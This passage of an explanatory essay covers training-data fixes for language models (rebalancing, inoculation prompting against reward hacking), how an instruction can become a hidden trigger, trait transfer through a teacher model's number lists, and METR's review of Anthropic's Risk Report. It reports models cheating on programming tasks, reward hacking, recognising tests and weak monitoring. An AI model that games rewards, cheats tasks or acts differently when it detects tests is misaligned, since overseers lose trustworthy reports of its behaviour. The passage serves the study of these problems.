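Developers may want to keep examples that cause a problem if they also teach something useful. They can then rebalance the data by adding examples that show where the behaviour should stop. This worked for Tülu 3's tendency to deny real inventions, and the model still rejected most false ones. Developers need to know which cue the model relies on and have correct answers for prompts that contain it. The new examples must otherwise resemble the old ones, or the model may learn another shortcut from the difference.

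Inoculation prompting, which Anthropic used against the effects of reward hacking, leaves the training answers unchanged but adds an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour. Developers leave this instruction out when people use the model. Eliciting a trait during training can reduce how much the model shows it later, according to the title of a paper cited in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026).

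This could work because, as in the model with two cues, an example's pull on the weights, $1-p$, shrinks as its answer becomes more probable. Suppose a model gives an insecure program a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary request, but 0.8 after an instruction to write insecure code. Adding the instruction reduces the pull from 0.99 to 0.2, so the example changes the model much less. Part of the remaining pull will strengthen the connection between the instruction and the insecure code, which does no harm as long as nobody gives that instruction.

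Inoculation doesn't require correct answers, but the developer must be able to describe what is wrong with the examples. The instruction doesn't have to mention the side effect, as Anthropic's line about the grading script showed. Describing the flaw would be difficult with data that looks ordinary, like the business training data for Claude Opus 4.7. It would be harder still with number lists from a teacher model that prefers owls, unless a method such as SALVE had already identified the link to owls.

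Rebalancing corrects the narrow behaviour, whereas Anthropic's inoculated model still cheated on programming tasks. An instruction that appears only with bad examples may also become a trigger, as the name Michael did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. A developer should therefore test the finished model with prompts that resemble the instruction.

### An outside review of Anthropic's methods

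Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models could have a severe form of misalignment that its tests have missed. It judges that misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts is very unlikely. One of the supporting arguments is weaker, and supports only the conclusion that the particular training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. The company also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

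METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed these arguments in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They attributed this less to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have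 detected a higher risk.
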